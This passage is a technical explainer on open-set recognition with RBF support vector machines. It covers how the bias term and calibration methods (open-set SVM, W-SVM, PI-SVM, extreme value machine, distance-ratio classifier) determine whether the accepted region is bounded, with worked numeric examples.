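Take a single feature, γ = 1, a positive support vector (a dog) at 0 and a negative one (a bird) at 2, each with a weight of 1. The score is

f(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 2)²) + b.

Small changes in b have large effects on what the classifier accepts:

| Bias b | Accepted points |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | From about −1.52 to 0.93 |
| 0 | Everything to the left of 1 |
| +0.1 | Everything to the left of 1.07 and everything to the right of 3.52 |

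All three classifiers accept the dog and reject the bird, and their boundaries between the two lie within 0.14 of each other. But they differ far from these examples, where the first rejects an animal at −1,000 and the other two accept it. The third also accepts an animal at 1,000, on the bird's side, because the bird's influence has faded there and only the bias remains.

With b = −0.1, the distance in the proof is √(ln 10), or 1.52, which matches the left end of the interval. The right end is much closer to the dog because the bird lowers the score there.

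### Zero bias

A negative bias is sufficient for a finite risk but not strictly necessary, although Mendes Júnior and colleagues describe it as both. A classifier with b = 0 can also have a bounded region, because its score tends to zero far from the training data and can approach zero from below.

In the example, the dog's kernel value at −10 is exp(−100) and the bird's is exp(−144). Both are tiny, but the dog's is about 10¹⁹ times larger, so the score is positive. In general, the outermost support vectors in a given direction determine the score's sign far out in that direction. Adding a second bird at −2 and giving each bird a weight of 0.5 makes a bird the outermost example on both sides. The classifier then accepts only the interval from −1.17 to 1.17.

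For the accepted region to be bounded, the birds must surround the dog in every direction. If the same three animals lie on a horizontal line in a plane, the classifier accepts an infinite vertical strip. With zero bias, the region is bounded if all the positive support vectors lie strictly inside the convex hull of the negative ones, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. If a positive support vector is a corner of the hull of all the support vectors, the region is unbounded.

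When the data have many features, the training points are usually corners of their convex hull. The 2013 object test trained each classifier on 140 images with 3,780 features, and 140 points in general position in that many dimensions are all corners of their hull. With a zero bias, such a classifier would accept an unbounded region.

Mendes Júnior (2018), in *Open-set recognition for different classifiers*, points out that software rounds very small kernel values to zero. If the software accepts only scores above zero, the region becomes bounded in practice. In the first zero-bias example, standard double-precision arithmetic would place the left end near −27.3. That limit comes from the number format, and with γ = 0.01 it would be ten times farther out, about 273 to the left of the dog.

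Training can also produce a bias of zero. An SVM trained on only the dog at 0 and the bird at 2 has a bias of exactly zero, because the two examples are mirror images of each other.

### Several known classes

A one-vs-rest system that rejects an input only when all its scores are negative accepts the union of its machines' regions. This union is bounded exactly when every region is bounded, so a single unbounded region makes the system accept inputs arbitrarily far away. In practice, every machine therefore needs a negative bias.

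Mendes Júnior illustrates this with an artificial dataset in the plane. Two compact classes lie side by side, and a third forms a ring around them. The SVMs for the two inner classes have biases of −0.832 and −0.86, but the bias for the ring is +0.594. A remote input gets roughly these three scores, so the system assigns it to the ring class. The training features lie between 0 and 1, and the scores are already close to the biases at (2, 2).

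The bias matters as well for PI-SVM, because its probability for a remote input is the one it assigns to a score of b.

### How often ordinary training gives a negative bias

Ordinary RBF SVMs often have the negative bias needed for a bounded region. Mendes Júnior and colleagues found that, on average across 22 datasets, 98.5% of the one-vs-rest machines had a negative bias, with a range of 93.3% to 100%. They suggest that this explains why other researchers had reported good results from RBF SVMs in detection, where one class of interest must be separated from many negatives.

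The share of machines with a negative bias overstates how often a complete system is bounded. If each of 12 machines independently had a 98.5% chance of a negative bias, all 12 would have one about 83% of the time. Positive biases may cluster in particular systems, which would make the true figure higher.

Their informal explanation is that in the one-vs-rest scheme the negatives outnumber the positives and come from several classes, so they are more likely to surround the positives. They also checked the one-vs-one scheme, which trains a separate SVM for each pair of classes, and found that only 50.3% of the biases were negative. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because swapping which class in a pair is the positive one reverses the sign of b, so choosing arbitrarily would make about 50% of the biases negative regardless of the data.

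The effect of numbers alone is easier to establish. Suppose γ is so large that different training examples have almost no similarity to each other, and the SVM tolerates no margin violations. Each example's score is then just b plus or minus its own weight. The scores must be 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, so each positive has a weight of 1 − b and each negative a weight of 1 + b. Ordinary SVM training also makes the positive and negative weights add up to the same total. With p positives and n negatives,

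p(1 − b) = n(1 + b), so b = (p − n)/(p + n).

In this extreme case, the bias is negative exactly when the negatives outnumber the positives, wherever the examples lie. With 40 dogs and 60 other animals, b is −0.2. If a researcher adds 40 more photographs of dogs, b rises to about +0.14, and the accepted region is no longer bounded because the classifier accepts inputs at any distance from the training examples.

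When γ is smaller, the bias also depends on where the training examples are, and changing γ can reverse its sign on the same data. Suppose there are dogs at −1, 0 and 1 and birds at −2 and 2. With γ = 0.1, the SVM has a bias of about −1.88 and accepts the interval from −1.53 to 1.53. With γ = 10, the bias is +0.2 because dogs outnumber birds, and the SVM accepts the whole line except for points within about 0.4 of a bird. Both versions classify all five training examples correctly, so comparing their training error doesn't favor the bounded one.

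An ordinary SVM's training objective does not reward a negative bias, so it does not guarantee a bounded region. The region is still often bounded in one-vs-rest training, because negative examples usually outnumber positive ones and tend to make the bias negative.

### The open-set SVM

Mendes Júnior and colleagues change the objective so that it does. They first called their method the specialized SVM and later the open-set SVM. It solves

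minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ + λb subject to yᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ measures how far example i violates the margin, and C sets the penalty for violations. The only new term is λb, where λ ≥ 0. A larger λ favours a lower bias. The authors describe this as a balance between the training error and the risk from unknown classes, although λb does not measure the volume of open space.

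SVM software usually solves an equivalent problem, the dual, in which the weights αᵢ are the unknowns. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero changes one line of that problem. Ordinary training requires Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0, and the open-set SVM requires

Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = λ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C as before.

The positive weights now add up to λ more than the negative ones. This raises the kernel sum around the dogs, which lets the bias fall while the dogs keep high scores. Existing solvers adjust two weights at a time and preserve Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ, so they need only a different starting point, in which each of the m_p positive examples has weight λ/m_p.

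Useful values of λ are below C × m_p. Lowering b by one unit reduces the objective by λ and adds at most C in violations for each positive example, so if λ were larger than C × m_p, the optimisation could lower b forever. At λ = C × m_p, every positive example has a weight of C and every negative one has a weight of zero, so the kernel sum is an unnormalised kernel density estimate of the dogs that ignores the birds.

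The last example shows the change at work. With γ = 10, the earlier calculation becomes

b = (p − n − λ)/(p + n) = (1 − λ)/5,

so any λ above 1 makes the bias negative. With λ = 2 it is −0.2, and the SVM accepts the stretch from about −1.4 to 1.4 apart from two very narrow gaps between the dogs.

### Choosing the parameters

Mendes Júnior and colleagues choose λ and γ by grid search, which trains a classifier for each combination of values and compares the classifiers' accuracy on examples held out of training. They assign an accuracy of minus infinity to any classifier with a zero or positive bias, so the search never selects one if a classifier with a negative bias is available.

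The system then trains a final model with the chosen values on all the training examples, and its bias may differ in sign from the bias found during the search. Mendes Júnior proves that some λ gives a negative bias under certain conditions on the kernel and C, but the search may not find it. If the final bias is zero or positive, he recommends training again with a larger λ, though he never had to do this in his experiments. The user can check the sign of each machine's bias after training.

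The method can also use an open-set grid search, which holds out about half of the negative classes during fitting and uses them only for validation. With seven known classes, each machine trains on its own class and three others, and validation checks whether it also rejects examples from the remaining three. This simulates unknown classes but would not by itself guarantee a negative bias.

It may nevertheless make a positive bias in the final model less likely. The final model trains on more negative classes than the models in the search, which tends to lower its bias. For example, with equally large classes, a very large γ and λ = 0, the formula above gives a bias of −0.5 for one class against three and −0.71 for one against six.

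### What a negative bias costs on known classes

An earlier version of the method left SVM training unchanged and replaced the bias b afterwards. For each γ, it tried several values between 0 and −|b|, and it kept the combination of γ and bias with the best validation accuracy. The ring's original bias was +0.594, so the lowest candidate is −0.594, which would lower every score by 1.19. Ring members on the margin, which score exactly 1, would fall to −0.19, so the classifier would reject some of its own training examples. A bias just below zero would leave them with a score of about 0.41, but the accepted region would be larger.

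A larger γ can help keep the classes apart after such a shift. Mendes Júnior and colleagues say the usual search for γ stops at 8, but they extended theirs to 32,768. At that value, the similarity between two points falls to 0.01 at a distance of about 0.012, compared with 0.76 for γ = 8. If the features lie between 0 and 1, a new dog has to be extremely close to a training example to be accepted, and the SVM may do little more than memorise the dogs it trained on.

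Adding λb to the objective partly avoids this problem, because the weights adjust to the lower bias. In the example with γ = 10, shifting the bias from +0.2 to −0.2 after training would lower the dogs' scores to 0.6. Training with λ = 2 gives the same bias but keeps their scores at 1. If λ is large enough, though, violating the margin for some dogs lowers the objective. In tests, the earlier version was slightly less accurate on known classes than some other classifiers in some settings.

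### Bounding the region with a threshold

A user can also bound the region of an ordinary RBF SVM by accepting only scores above a threshold t that is strictly greater than the bias b. This is the same as changing the bias to b − t, which is negative. Setting t = b would recreate the zero-bias case. For SVMs without a bias term, Mendes Júnior adds a small negative constant, such as −0.1 or −0.000001, to the score after training.

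The one-vs-one scheme needs a different kind of threshold. Each of its machines assigns an unbounded region to at least one of its two classes, whatever the bias, and the usual vote among the machines always selects a known class. To reject inputs, researchers often convert the scores into probabilities, combine them into one probability per class and reject an input if the highest probability falls below a threshold.

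Far from the data, each machine's score approaches that machine's bias term, so the combined probabilities approach constants. Mendes Júnior calls the largest of these constants T and shows that a threshold above T bounds the accepted region, while one below T does not. A user can compute T from the trained machines without any examples from unknown classes.

For the ring dataset, T was about 0.876 with the parameters he used. A system that required a probability of 0.8 would therefore have accepted inputs at any distance, even though that threshold seems strict. Any threshold high enough to reject the remote points would also have rejected some points between the classes, close to the training data, because their probabilities were even lower.

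## W-SVM and PI-SVM: calibrating scores with extreme value theory

A probability threshold bounds the region an SVM accepts only if inputs far from the training data get probabilities below the threshold. Whether they do depends on how the system converts scores into probabilities. In 2014, Scheirer, Jain and Boult proposed two classifiers that base this conversion on a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, fitted to the training scores closest to the SVM's boundary. The Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM, also requires a one-class SVM to accept the input. PI-SVM, named after the "probability of inclusion" it estimates, does not have this requirement.

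Jain and colleagues motivate combining one-class and binary SVMs with a small example that has two known classes and some unknown points. A one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, trained on class 1, rejects the unknown points but accepts most of class 2. A binary SVM with the same kernel separates the two classes but accepts the unknown points as class 1. One-class SVMs alone are therefore unattractive, and Geng and colleagues note that novelty detection remains rather poor even when each known class has its own one-class model. W-SVM uses both kinds of classifier, while PI-SVM uses only the binary one and tries to reject unknown points through calibration.

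### Platt's sigmoid and the missing classes

The most widely used conversion is Platt's sigmoid,

P(dog | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(A f(x) + B)).

Platt's method splits the training data into parts, scores each part with an SVM trained on the rest, and picks the A and B that best fit the labels. With A = −2 and B = 0, for example, a score of 1 becomes a probability of 0.88 and a score of −1 becomes 0.12.

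The method assigns any probability not given to the dog class to the known negatives. Jain and colleagues object that it therefore treats every score as coming from a known positive or a known negative. An input that looks unlike frogs and birds gets a higher probability of being a dog, even if it belongs to an unknown class, such as raccoons.

The sigmoid also leaves the accepted region unbounded in many cases. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an RBF SVM whose sigmoid gives unbounded space a probability of about 100%. That description fits a linear SVM better. With an RBF kernel, the score of a remote input tends to the bias term b, so its probability tends to 1/(1 + exp(Ab + B)), which can be high or low. One inner class in the ring dataset had a bias of −0.832, so with the A and B above, a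 remote input would get a probability of about 0.16. The SVM itself rejects that input because its score is negative, but a system that accepts any probability above 0.1 would accept it.

Jain and colleagues also argue that calibration is well defined only near the decision boundary, where probabilities are close to one half. They cite a theorem that links accurate probabilities to the number of support vectors. To estimate probabilities accurately between 0.1 and 0.9, say, a classifier needs many support vectors in that range, and fast classifiers have few. The training examples near the boundary are the extremes of their classes, so Jain and colleagues turn to extreme value theory. This last step is loose, because the theorem restricts where probabilities can be accurate but does not imply that a Weibull curve gives accurate ones there.

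### Unnormalised posteriors

The posterior probability of a class is its probability after the classifier has seen the input. Bayes' rule computes it as

P(y | x) = ρ(y) p(x | y) / Σₖ ρ(k) p(x | k),

where ρ(y) is the prior probability of class y and p(x | y) measures how readily that class produces x. The sum has to include every class that might occur, which is impossible when some classes are unknown.

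Jain and colleagues leave out the denominator. They write the posterior as a constant ξ times the numerator and set ξ to 1, so the posterior is unnormalised. Its values need not add up to 1 over the classes, but for a given input they rank the known classes in the same order as the normalised posterior would, because the denominator is the same for every class.

Rejecting inputs with a fixed threshold on the unnormalised value is harder to justify, because the denominator varies between inputs and so the same threshold corresponds to different true probabilities. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that ξ could be very large or very small, "which changes the true probability".

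### Why the lowest scores might follow a Weibull distribution

Extreme value theory describes the largest or smallest value in a large sample. In its central theorem, the values are independent and come from one distribution. If the smallest value, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as the sample grows, that limit belongs to one of three families. The same holds for the largest value. This is useful for calibration because a model of the extremes, unlike a Gaussian model, doesn't have to match the shape of the middle of the distribution.

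The Weibull case is short enough to derive. Suppose that dog scores cannot fall below some value τ, and that the chance of a score within a small distance t of τ is about ct^κ, for some positive constants c and κ. The chance that all n scores in a sample exceed τ + t is then

(1 − ct^κ)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nct^κ).

The probability that the lowest score is at most s is therefore about

W(s) = 1 − exp(−((s − τ)/λ)^κ) for s > τ, and 0 otherwise,

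with λ = (nc)^(−1/κ). This is the Weibull distribution. Its location τ is the lowest possible score, its scale λ sets how far the curve spreads, and its shape κ sets how gradually it starts to rise. Flipping the signs of the scores gives the reverse Weibull distribution, which applies to the highest value when scores have an upper limit.

*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) presents the choice of distribution as determined by the bound alone, with a Weibull for scores bounded below and a reverse Weibull for scores bounded above. Strictly, the scores must also thin out near the bound like a power of t, as in the derivation. If they thin out much faster, the limit belongs to a different family.

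### How well SVM scores meet the assumptions

The sample must be large because the theorem describes a limit. A class with 30 training images, as in one of the 2013 object tests, provides few extremes.

The theorem also concerns only the lowest score in each sample, whereas these methods take several low scores from a single sample and fit the curve to all of them. Under the assumption in the derivation, such scores follow the power law ct^κ up to the edge of the selected group. The Weibull curve has the same shape as the power law near τ but differs from it higher up. The Weibull curve may still be useful, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is the correct one.

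The scores are probably not independent either. A single SVM produces them all after training on those same examples, and the optimisation pushes many scores to the same value. A positive support vector scores exactly 1 if it lies on the margin and less than 1 if it violates the margin, while every other positive example scores at least 1, so the lowest scores in the class belong to its support vectors.

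This affects the choice of tail size, the number of low scores used in the fit. PI-SVM sets it to 1.5 times the number of positive support vectors. With 20 positive support vectors, the fit uses the 30 lowest positive scores. If no dog violates the margin, 20 of those scores equal 1, apart from small numerical errors, but a Weibull distribution would almost never produce a tie.

A small tail makes the fit noisy, and a large one includes ordinary dogs that are far from the boundary. If enlarging the tail raised λ from 1.2 to 2, with τ = 0 and κ = 3, the inclusion probability for an input with a score of 0.7 would drop from 0.18 to 0.04, which could turn an acceptance into a rejection.

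PI-SVM's algorithm fits its curve to the scores of examples that the SVM trained on. New dogs will often score lower than the training dogs, so the curve may be too strict for them. Platt's method avoids this problem by scoring examples that the SVM did not train on.

### How W-SVM labels an input

W-SVM trains two SVMs for each known class, both with RBF kernels. One is a one-class SVM that sees only that class, and the other is a binary SVM that separates it from the remaining known classes. A new input x then goes through five steps:

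1. The one-class SVM for class y gives an estimate P_O(y | x). If it is above a threshold δ_τ, the indicator ι_y is 1, and otherwise it is 0. This is the gate. Its threshold is low, typically 0.001, because the gate only has to stop inputs with almost no support from the class.
2. The binary SVM gives a score s. A Weibull curve fitted to the lowest scores of the positive training examples converts s into the inclusion probability, P_η = 1 − exp(−((s − τ)/λ)^κ), or 0 if s is at or below τ.
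3. A reverse Weibull curve fitted to the highest scores of the known negatives converts s into the exclusion probability, P_ψ = exp(−((τ′ − s)/λ′)^κ′), or 1 if s is at or above τ′.
4. W-SVM multiplies the two probabilities and the indicator.
5. The class with the largest product wins if that product is at least a second threshold, δ_R. Otherwise the input is labelled "unknown".

In symbols, the rule is

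y* = argmax over y of P_η(y | x) × P_ψ(y | x) × ι_y, subject to the winning product being at least δ_R.

The inclusion probability is high if the input scores above most borderline dogs, and the exclusion probability is high if it scores above most borderline frogs and birds. In a closed set, "is a dog" and "is not one of the others" are the same event, so one probability is enough. With unknown classes they are different events, because a raccoon is neither a dog nor one of the known negatives.

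Multiplying the two probabilities would give the probability of both events if the events were independent. But both probabilities come from the same score, so their product is better read as a combined score than as a probability. The 2020 paper on one-vs-rest networks uses the same product with a neural network in place of the binary SVM.

Geng and Chen find both thresholds hard to set, especially δ_R, because there is usually no prior knowledge about the unknown classes.

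### PI-SVM's single model

PI-SVM keeps the binary SVMs and the inclusion probability. For each known class, training goes as follows:

1. Score the class's training examples with its binary RBF SVM and keep the positive scores.
2. Select the lowest of them, up to 1.5 times the number of positive support vectors.
3. Fit τ, λ and κ to the selected scores by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make those scores most probable.

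A new input with score s then gets the value

P_I(y | x) = ρ(y) × (1 − exp(−((s − τ)/λ)^κ)),

and PI-SVM chooses the class with the highest value if it reaches the threshold δ. (The paper's formula has x where the score s should be.)

Jain and colleagues deliberately keep negative data out of the probability model. Scheirer and colleagues had earlier calibrated visual attributes by exclusion, so that the probability of "female" was one minus the probability of "male". This can work when there are only two possible answers, but in an open set, ruling out the known alternatives still leaves all the unknown ones. The negatives still influence PI-SVM indirectly, because its binary SVM is trained on them.

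For six known digits, PI-SVM requires six SVMs and six inclusion curves. W-SVM requires 12 SVMs, six inclusion curves and six exclusion curves. It also evaluates the one-class SVMs for each new input, and the user has to choose their parameters and the gate threshold. According to the UCCS project page for the two methods, W-SVM is generally more accurate but takes more computation.

The PI-SVM formula has the form of Bayes' rule, but it replaces p(x | y), the density of x among dogs, with the Weibull curve, which measures how high the input scores relative to borderline dogs. The curve keeps rising with the score, whereas a density would fall again for scores higher than dogs usually reach.

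The priors cause a more practical problem, because their absolute sizes matter when the best class's score is compared with a threshold. Jain and colleagues say that only the relative sizes matter, so that the priors could, for instance, sum to one over the known classes, but this is true only for choosing the best class. With six known digits and priors of 1/6, P_I cannot exceed 0.17. An inclusion probability must then reach 0.42, instead of 0.07, to meet a threshold of 0.07, and a threshold of 0.23 rejects everything. The calculations below set each ρ(y) to 1.

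### A raccoon with invented scores

Suppose both classifiers are trained on dogs, frogs and birds, and are then given a raccoon. The numbers in this example are invented. The raccoon's binary scores are 0.7 for dog and 0.5 for frog, and its bird score is low enough to rule out bird. Both inclusion curves have τ = 0 and κ = 3, with λ = 1.2 for dogs and 0.8 for frogs. Both exclusion curves have τ′ = 1 and κ′ = 2, with λ′ = 1.5 for the dog SVM and 1 for the frog SVM. The thresholds δ and δ_R are both 0.1.

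For the dog class, the inclusion probability is 1 − exp(−(0.7/1.2)³), or about 0.18, and the exclusion probability is exp(−(0.3/1.5)²), or about 0.96. The same calculations for the frog class complete the table:

| Quantity | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|
| Binary SVM score | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.180 | 0.217 |
| Exclusion probability | 0.961 | 0.779 |
| Product | 0.173 | 0.169 |
| One-class estimate for the gate | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |

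An ordinary one-vs-rest SVM would label the raccoon a dog, because 0.7 is the higher score. PI-SVM labels it a frog. Borderline frogs tend to score lower than borderline dogs, so a score of 0.5 gives a higher probability of inclusion for frog than 0.7 does for dog. The exclusion probabilities narrowly favor dog, because a score of 0.5 is less unusual among the frog machine's negatives than 0.7 is among the dog machine's. None of these comparisons identifies the raccoon as unknown. W-SVM rejects it only because both one-class estimates are below the 0.001 threshold.

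If the one-class estimates were 0.02 and 0.01, the gates would be open and W-SVM would classify the raccoon as a dog. The gate cannot reject a raccoon that resembles the training dogs this closely.

### What calibration can and cannot change

Platt's sigmoid and the Weibull curve never fall as the score rises, and neither does the product of inclusion and exclusion. For a single known class, putting a threshold on any of them therefore amounts to requiring a minimum score from the binary SVM. PI-SVM's threshold δ, for example, corresponds to the score

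s* = τ + λ(−ln(1 − δ))^(1/κ).

Calibration always gives two inputs with the same dog score the same dog probability, even if one lies among the dogs and the other is far away. It determines the cut-off for each class and, when there are several classes, which one wins. Only the gate in W-SVM adds separate evidence about where the dogs are.

The same probability threshold can be strict for one calibration and very lenient for another. In the digit test, the openness-based rule sets the threshold at about 0.07. With the dog curve above, PI-SVM then requires a score of at least 0.50. The Platt sigmoid with A = −2 and B = 0 reaches a probability of 0.07 at a score of −1.29, which is below the score of a typical known negative on the margin, so a Platt-calibrated SVM with that threshold would hardly reject anything. Some of PI-SVM's advantage over Platt's method may come from this difference,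 and tuning a separate threshold for each method would have been a fairer test.

### The 2014 experiments

These tests are now mainly of historical interest because their data and features are old. Jain and colleagues repeated the 2013 object test and also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A one-vs-rest SVM trained on all ten digits classifies about 98% of MNIST images correctly. When they trained such an SVM on only the digits 0 to 5 and tested it on all ten, its accuracy dropped significantly, even though it could reject inputs with a low Platt probability. PI-SVM remained more accurate as the number of unknown digits grew.

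If the ten digits are equally common, an SVM that never rejects can get at most 60% right, because it mislabels every image of the four unknown digits. A classifier that rejected everything would get 40%. Most of the fall from 98% could therefore come from rejecting too few images of unknown digits, even if the SVM still tells the known digits apart as well as before.

Scheirer, Jain and Boult tested W-SVM on open-set object detection and optical character recognition, and report that it was significantly better than the state of the art on both. Statistical significance does not measure the size of the improvement, and because they compared complete systems, we cannot tell whether the gate, the inclusion curve or the exclusion curve produced it.

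### A later comparison on network attacks

Cruz and colleagues compared W-SVM with a Platt-calibrated RBF SVM on KDDCUP'99, a dataset of network connections, each described by 41 features and labelled as normal or as a specific kind of attack. Some kinds of attack occur only in the test set, so the task is already open-set. Removing duplicates left 1,074,974 training records and 77,216 test records. Cruz and colleagues then reduced two very large training classes by a factor of 100 and dropped classes with fewer than 20 training examples.

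Both classifiers used C = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, selected by a search over the training data. Without rejection, the Platt-calibrated SVM classified 91.1% of the test records correctly and W-SVM 90.1%. With probability thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3, both reached 91.5%.

More than 95% of the test data came from known classes, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of rejection. Cruz and colleagues therefore computed a weighted average of accuracy on known and unknown records. W-SVM was slightly behind when unknown records had no weight, but ahead once their weight reached 7%. Its advantage on unknown records must therefore be at least 13 times its disadvantage on known ones (0.93/0.07 ≈ 13). This is good evidence that W-SVM rejected unknown attacks more often, although choosing thresholds separately might have narrowed the gap.

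The bounded region may have contributed little to this result. Cruz and colleagues scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1, so the squared distance between two records is at most 41. If the gate also used γ = 0.1, the one-class score of every record would be at least exp(−4.1), or about 0.017. A threshold of 0.001 on that score would let every record through. With those settings, the bounded region would contain the entire range of the data, so W-SVM's advantage would have to come from how it converts binary scores into probabilities.

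Cruz and colleagues caution that the dataset is too old to benchmark modern networks. They present the experiment as a check of the theory.

### The gate bounds W-SVM

W-SVM can label an input "dog" only if the one-class SVM for dogs gives it a score that passes a threshold. This SVM has an RBF kernel and no bias term, so its score abates with distance from the training data. By the theorem for CAP models, any positive threshold therefore limits the inputs that pass to a bounded region. The binary SVM and its two curves can only remove points from that region. The same holds for each of the finitely many known classes, so the whole accepted region is bounded.

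If the gate compares the one-class score directly with δ_τ = 0.001, then by the distance formula for the one-class SVM, every accepted input lies within 2.63 of a training example of its class when γ = 1. If the system first converts the score into a probability with a fitted curve, the proof also requires the curve to map a score of zero to a value below δ_τ.

The gate threshold must be positive. Before rounding, an RBF score is never exactly zero, so a threshold of zero admits every input. At least one public version of the W-SVM software defaults to zero.

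Mendes Júnior and colleagues emphasise that W-SVM's bound comes from the one-class models, not from extreme value theory. Geng and Chen describe the second stage as a CAP model too, but its probabilities need not fall to zero with distance. Far from the data, the binary score tends to b, so the product tends to P_η × P_ψ evaluated at b. If b is positive, this value can exceed δ_R, and then only the gate rejects remote inputs.

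### PI-SVM far from the training data

PI-SVM has no gate, and its original paper does not prove that its region is bounded. Mendes Júnior and colleagues, including PI-SVM co-inventor Boult, pointed this out in a 2019 revision of their paper. They add that the region can be unbounded when the bias term falls within the range of scores used to fit the Weibull curve.

Following a single class outwards shows why. Let W be its fitted curve, and let δ be above zero.

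1. As x moves away from all the support vectors, the kernel terms vanish and the score tends to b.
2. The Weibull curve has no jumps, so the inclusion probability tends to W(b).
3. If W(b) is less than δ, there is a distance beyond which every input gets a probability below δ. PI-SVM rejects all of them, and the region is bounded.
4. If W(b) is greater than δ, there is a distance beyond which every input gets a probability above δ. PI-SVM accepts all of them, and the region is unbounded.

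If W(b) equals δ, the outcome depends on whether the score approaches b from above or below, much as it does for an ordinary SVM with a bias of zero. To rule out acceptance far from the data when there are several known classes, W(b) has to be below δ for every class.

The ring class in the earlier dataset had a bias of +0.594. If it had the invented dog curve, with τ = 0, λ = 1.2 and κ = 3, a remote input would get an inclusion probability of about 0.11. PI-SVM would label every remote input a member of the ring at a threshold of 0.07 and reject them all at 0.23. The same bias, which is within the range of a typical fit, allows both results. The condition that Mendes Júnior and colleagues give is therefore a warning sign, and the threshold determines whether the region is unbounded.

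A negative bias usually keeps the accepted region bounded, but does not guarantee it. PI-SVM fits only positive scores, yet the fitted location τ can be negative. Suppose τ is −1, λ is 2 and κ is 3. With a bias b of −0.1, an ordinary SVM rejects every remote input, so its accepted region is bounded. The Weibull curve gives such an input a probability of 1 − exp(−(0.9/2)³), or about 0.09, so PI-SVM accepts it at a threshold of 0.07, which makes the accepted region unbounded.

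The fit does not force W(b) below the threshold, so no proof can cover every PI-SVM. The region is probably still bounded in most cases, because one-vs-rest machines usually have a negative bias, which gives W(b) = 0 if τ is zero or more.

Users can also check their own system by computing W(b) for each class, which requires only the class's fitted parameters and bias. A threshold above the largest W(b) guarantees a bounded region. If the priors are not 1, each W(b) must first be multiplied by its class's prior. For the ring class above, the threshold would have to exceed 0.11. This would raise the minimum score for ring members from 0.50 to about 0.59, so PI-SVM would reject some genuine members that it otherwise accepts.

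## Later bounded classifiers and how the methods compare

PI-SVM can accept inputs at any distance because an SVM's score approaches its bias term far from the training data. Two later classifiers avoid this problem by using distances to training examples directly. The extreme value machine (EVM) of Rudd and colleagues gives each training example's label its own distance limit. The distance-ratio classifier, which Mendes Júnior, de Souza and colleagues published in 2017, compares an input's distances to two examples from different classes. Both need at least two known classes because they use the gap between classes to set how far a label extends.

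### The extreme value machine

W-SVM and PI-SVM fit Weibull curves to the scores of a finished SVM. The EVM fits one curve per training example, and fits it to distances. For an example xᵢ, training has three steps:

1. Find the τ nearest training examples of other classes. The number τ is the tail size.
2. Halve their distances from xᵢ. Half the distance to a frog is where the boundary would fall if that frog were the dog's nearest rival.
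3. Fit a Weibull curve with scale λᵢ and shape κᵢ to these halved distances.

An input x then gets the inclusion probability

Ψᵢ(x) = exp(−(‖x − xᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ),

which is the fitted probability that the boundary lies farther from xᵢ than x does. The probability of a class is the highest Ψᵢ among its examples, or the average of the k highest. The EVM picks the class with the highest probability if it reaches a threshold δ, and otherwise labels the input "unknown".

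Rudd and colleagues argue that the smallest halved distances must follow a Weibull distribution because distances cannot be negative. This argument has the same gaps as the one for the lowest SVM scores.

The proof that the region is bounded is short. If Ψᵢ(x) ≥ δ, then

‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ λᵢ(ln(1/δ))^(1/κᵢ).

For any positive threshold δ, every accepted input lies in one of finitely many balls around training examples, so the EVM is a CAP model. This also holds when the EVM averages the k highest probabilities, because the average cannot reach δ unless the highest probability does.

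For example, suppose a dog is at the origin of a plane and the three nearest frogs are at (4, 0), (5, 0) and (6, 0). With τ = 3, the halved distances are 2, 2.5 and 3, and the best-fitting curve has κ ≈ 7.1 and λ ≈ 2.68. A raccoon at (0, 3.5) gets an inclusion probability of about 0.001, so the EVM rejects it at δ = 0.1, where the accepted ball has a radius of 3.01. Because the curve is steep, the threshold has little effect on the radius, which is 2.54 for δ = 0.5 and 3.51 for δ = 0.001.

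The distance to the frogs matters much more. If the frogs were ten times as far away, λ would be ten times as large and the ball's radius would be 30.1. The EVM would then accept a raccoon 20 units from the dog. The region is bounded in both cases, but its size depends on which other classes are in the training data.

### Fewer examples and the choice of tail size

Storing a curve for every training example takes a lot of memory, so the EVM discards redundant ones. An example is redundant, or covered, if the curve of another example in its class gives it a probability of at least 0.5. Finding the smallest set of examples that covers all the others is the set cover problem, for which no fast exact method is known. The EVM uses an approximation that repeatedly keeps the example covering the most remaining ones. In a test on ImageNet photographs, it kept 16,309 of 64,817 examples after learning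 50 classes. Discarding a curve only removes a ball from the accepted region, so the region stays bounded.

The tail size, τ, is harder to choose. Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that extreme value theory gives no principled way to set τ, which affects the results more than any other setting. They used cross-class validation, treating some training classes as unknown, and selected 75 for a dataset of letters (0.5% of its training examples) and 33,998 for ImageNet (about half of the examples in the first batch).

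Half of a dataset is an odd choice for "extreme" values. Rudd and colleagues argue that boundary points can lie in many more directions in a space with 4,096 features than in one with 16. They calculate that τ is 0.17 per feature and class in both cases. But for the letters, this is roughly right only if all 26 count as classes, which gives 0.18. Counting only the 15 letters that the classifier knew gives 0.31.

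### The distance-ratio classifier

The distance-ratio classifier has no curves to fit. As Geng and Chen describe it, the classifier finds the nearest training example u₁ to an input s, and then the nearest example u₂ of any other class. It computes

v = d(s, u₁) / d(s, u₂),

where d is Euclidean distance. If v is at most a threshold σ between 0 and 1, the input gets the label of u₁. Otherwise it is "unknown".

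The raccoon at (0, 3.5) is 3.5 from the dog and 5.32 from the nearest frog, so its ratio is 0.66. With σ = 0.7, the classifier labels it a dog. Other inputs show where the two methods differ:

| Input | EVM probability for dog | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| (2, 0), halfway to the nearest frog | 0.88 | 1 |
| (0, 3.5), the raccoon | 0.001 | 0.66 |
| (−9, 0), directly away from the frogs | Practically 0 | 0.69 |
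| (0, 100) | Practically 0 | 0.999 |

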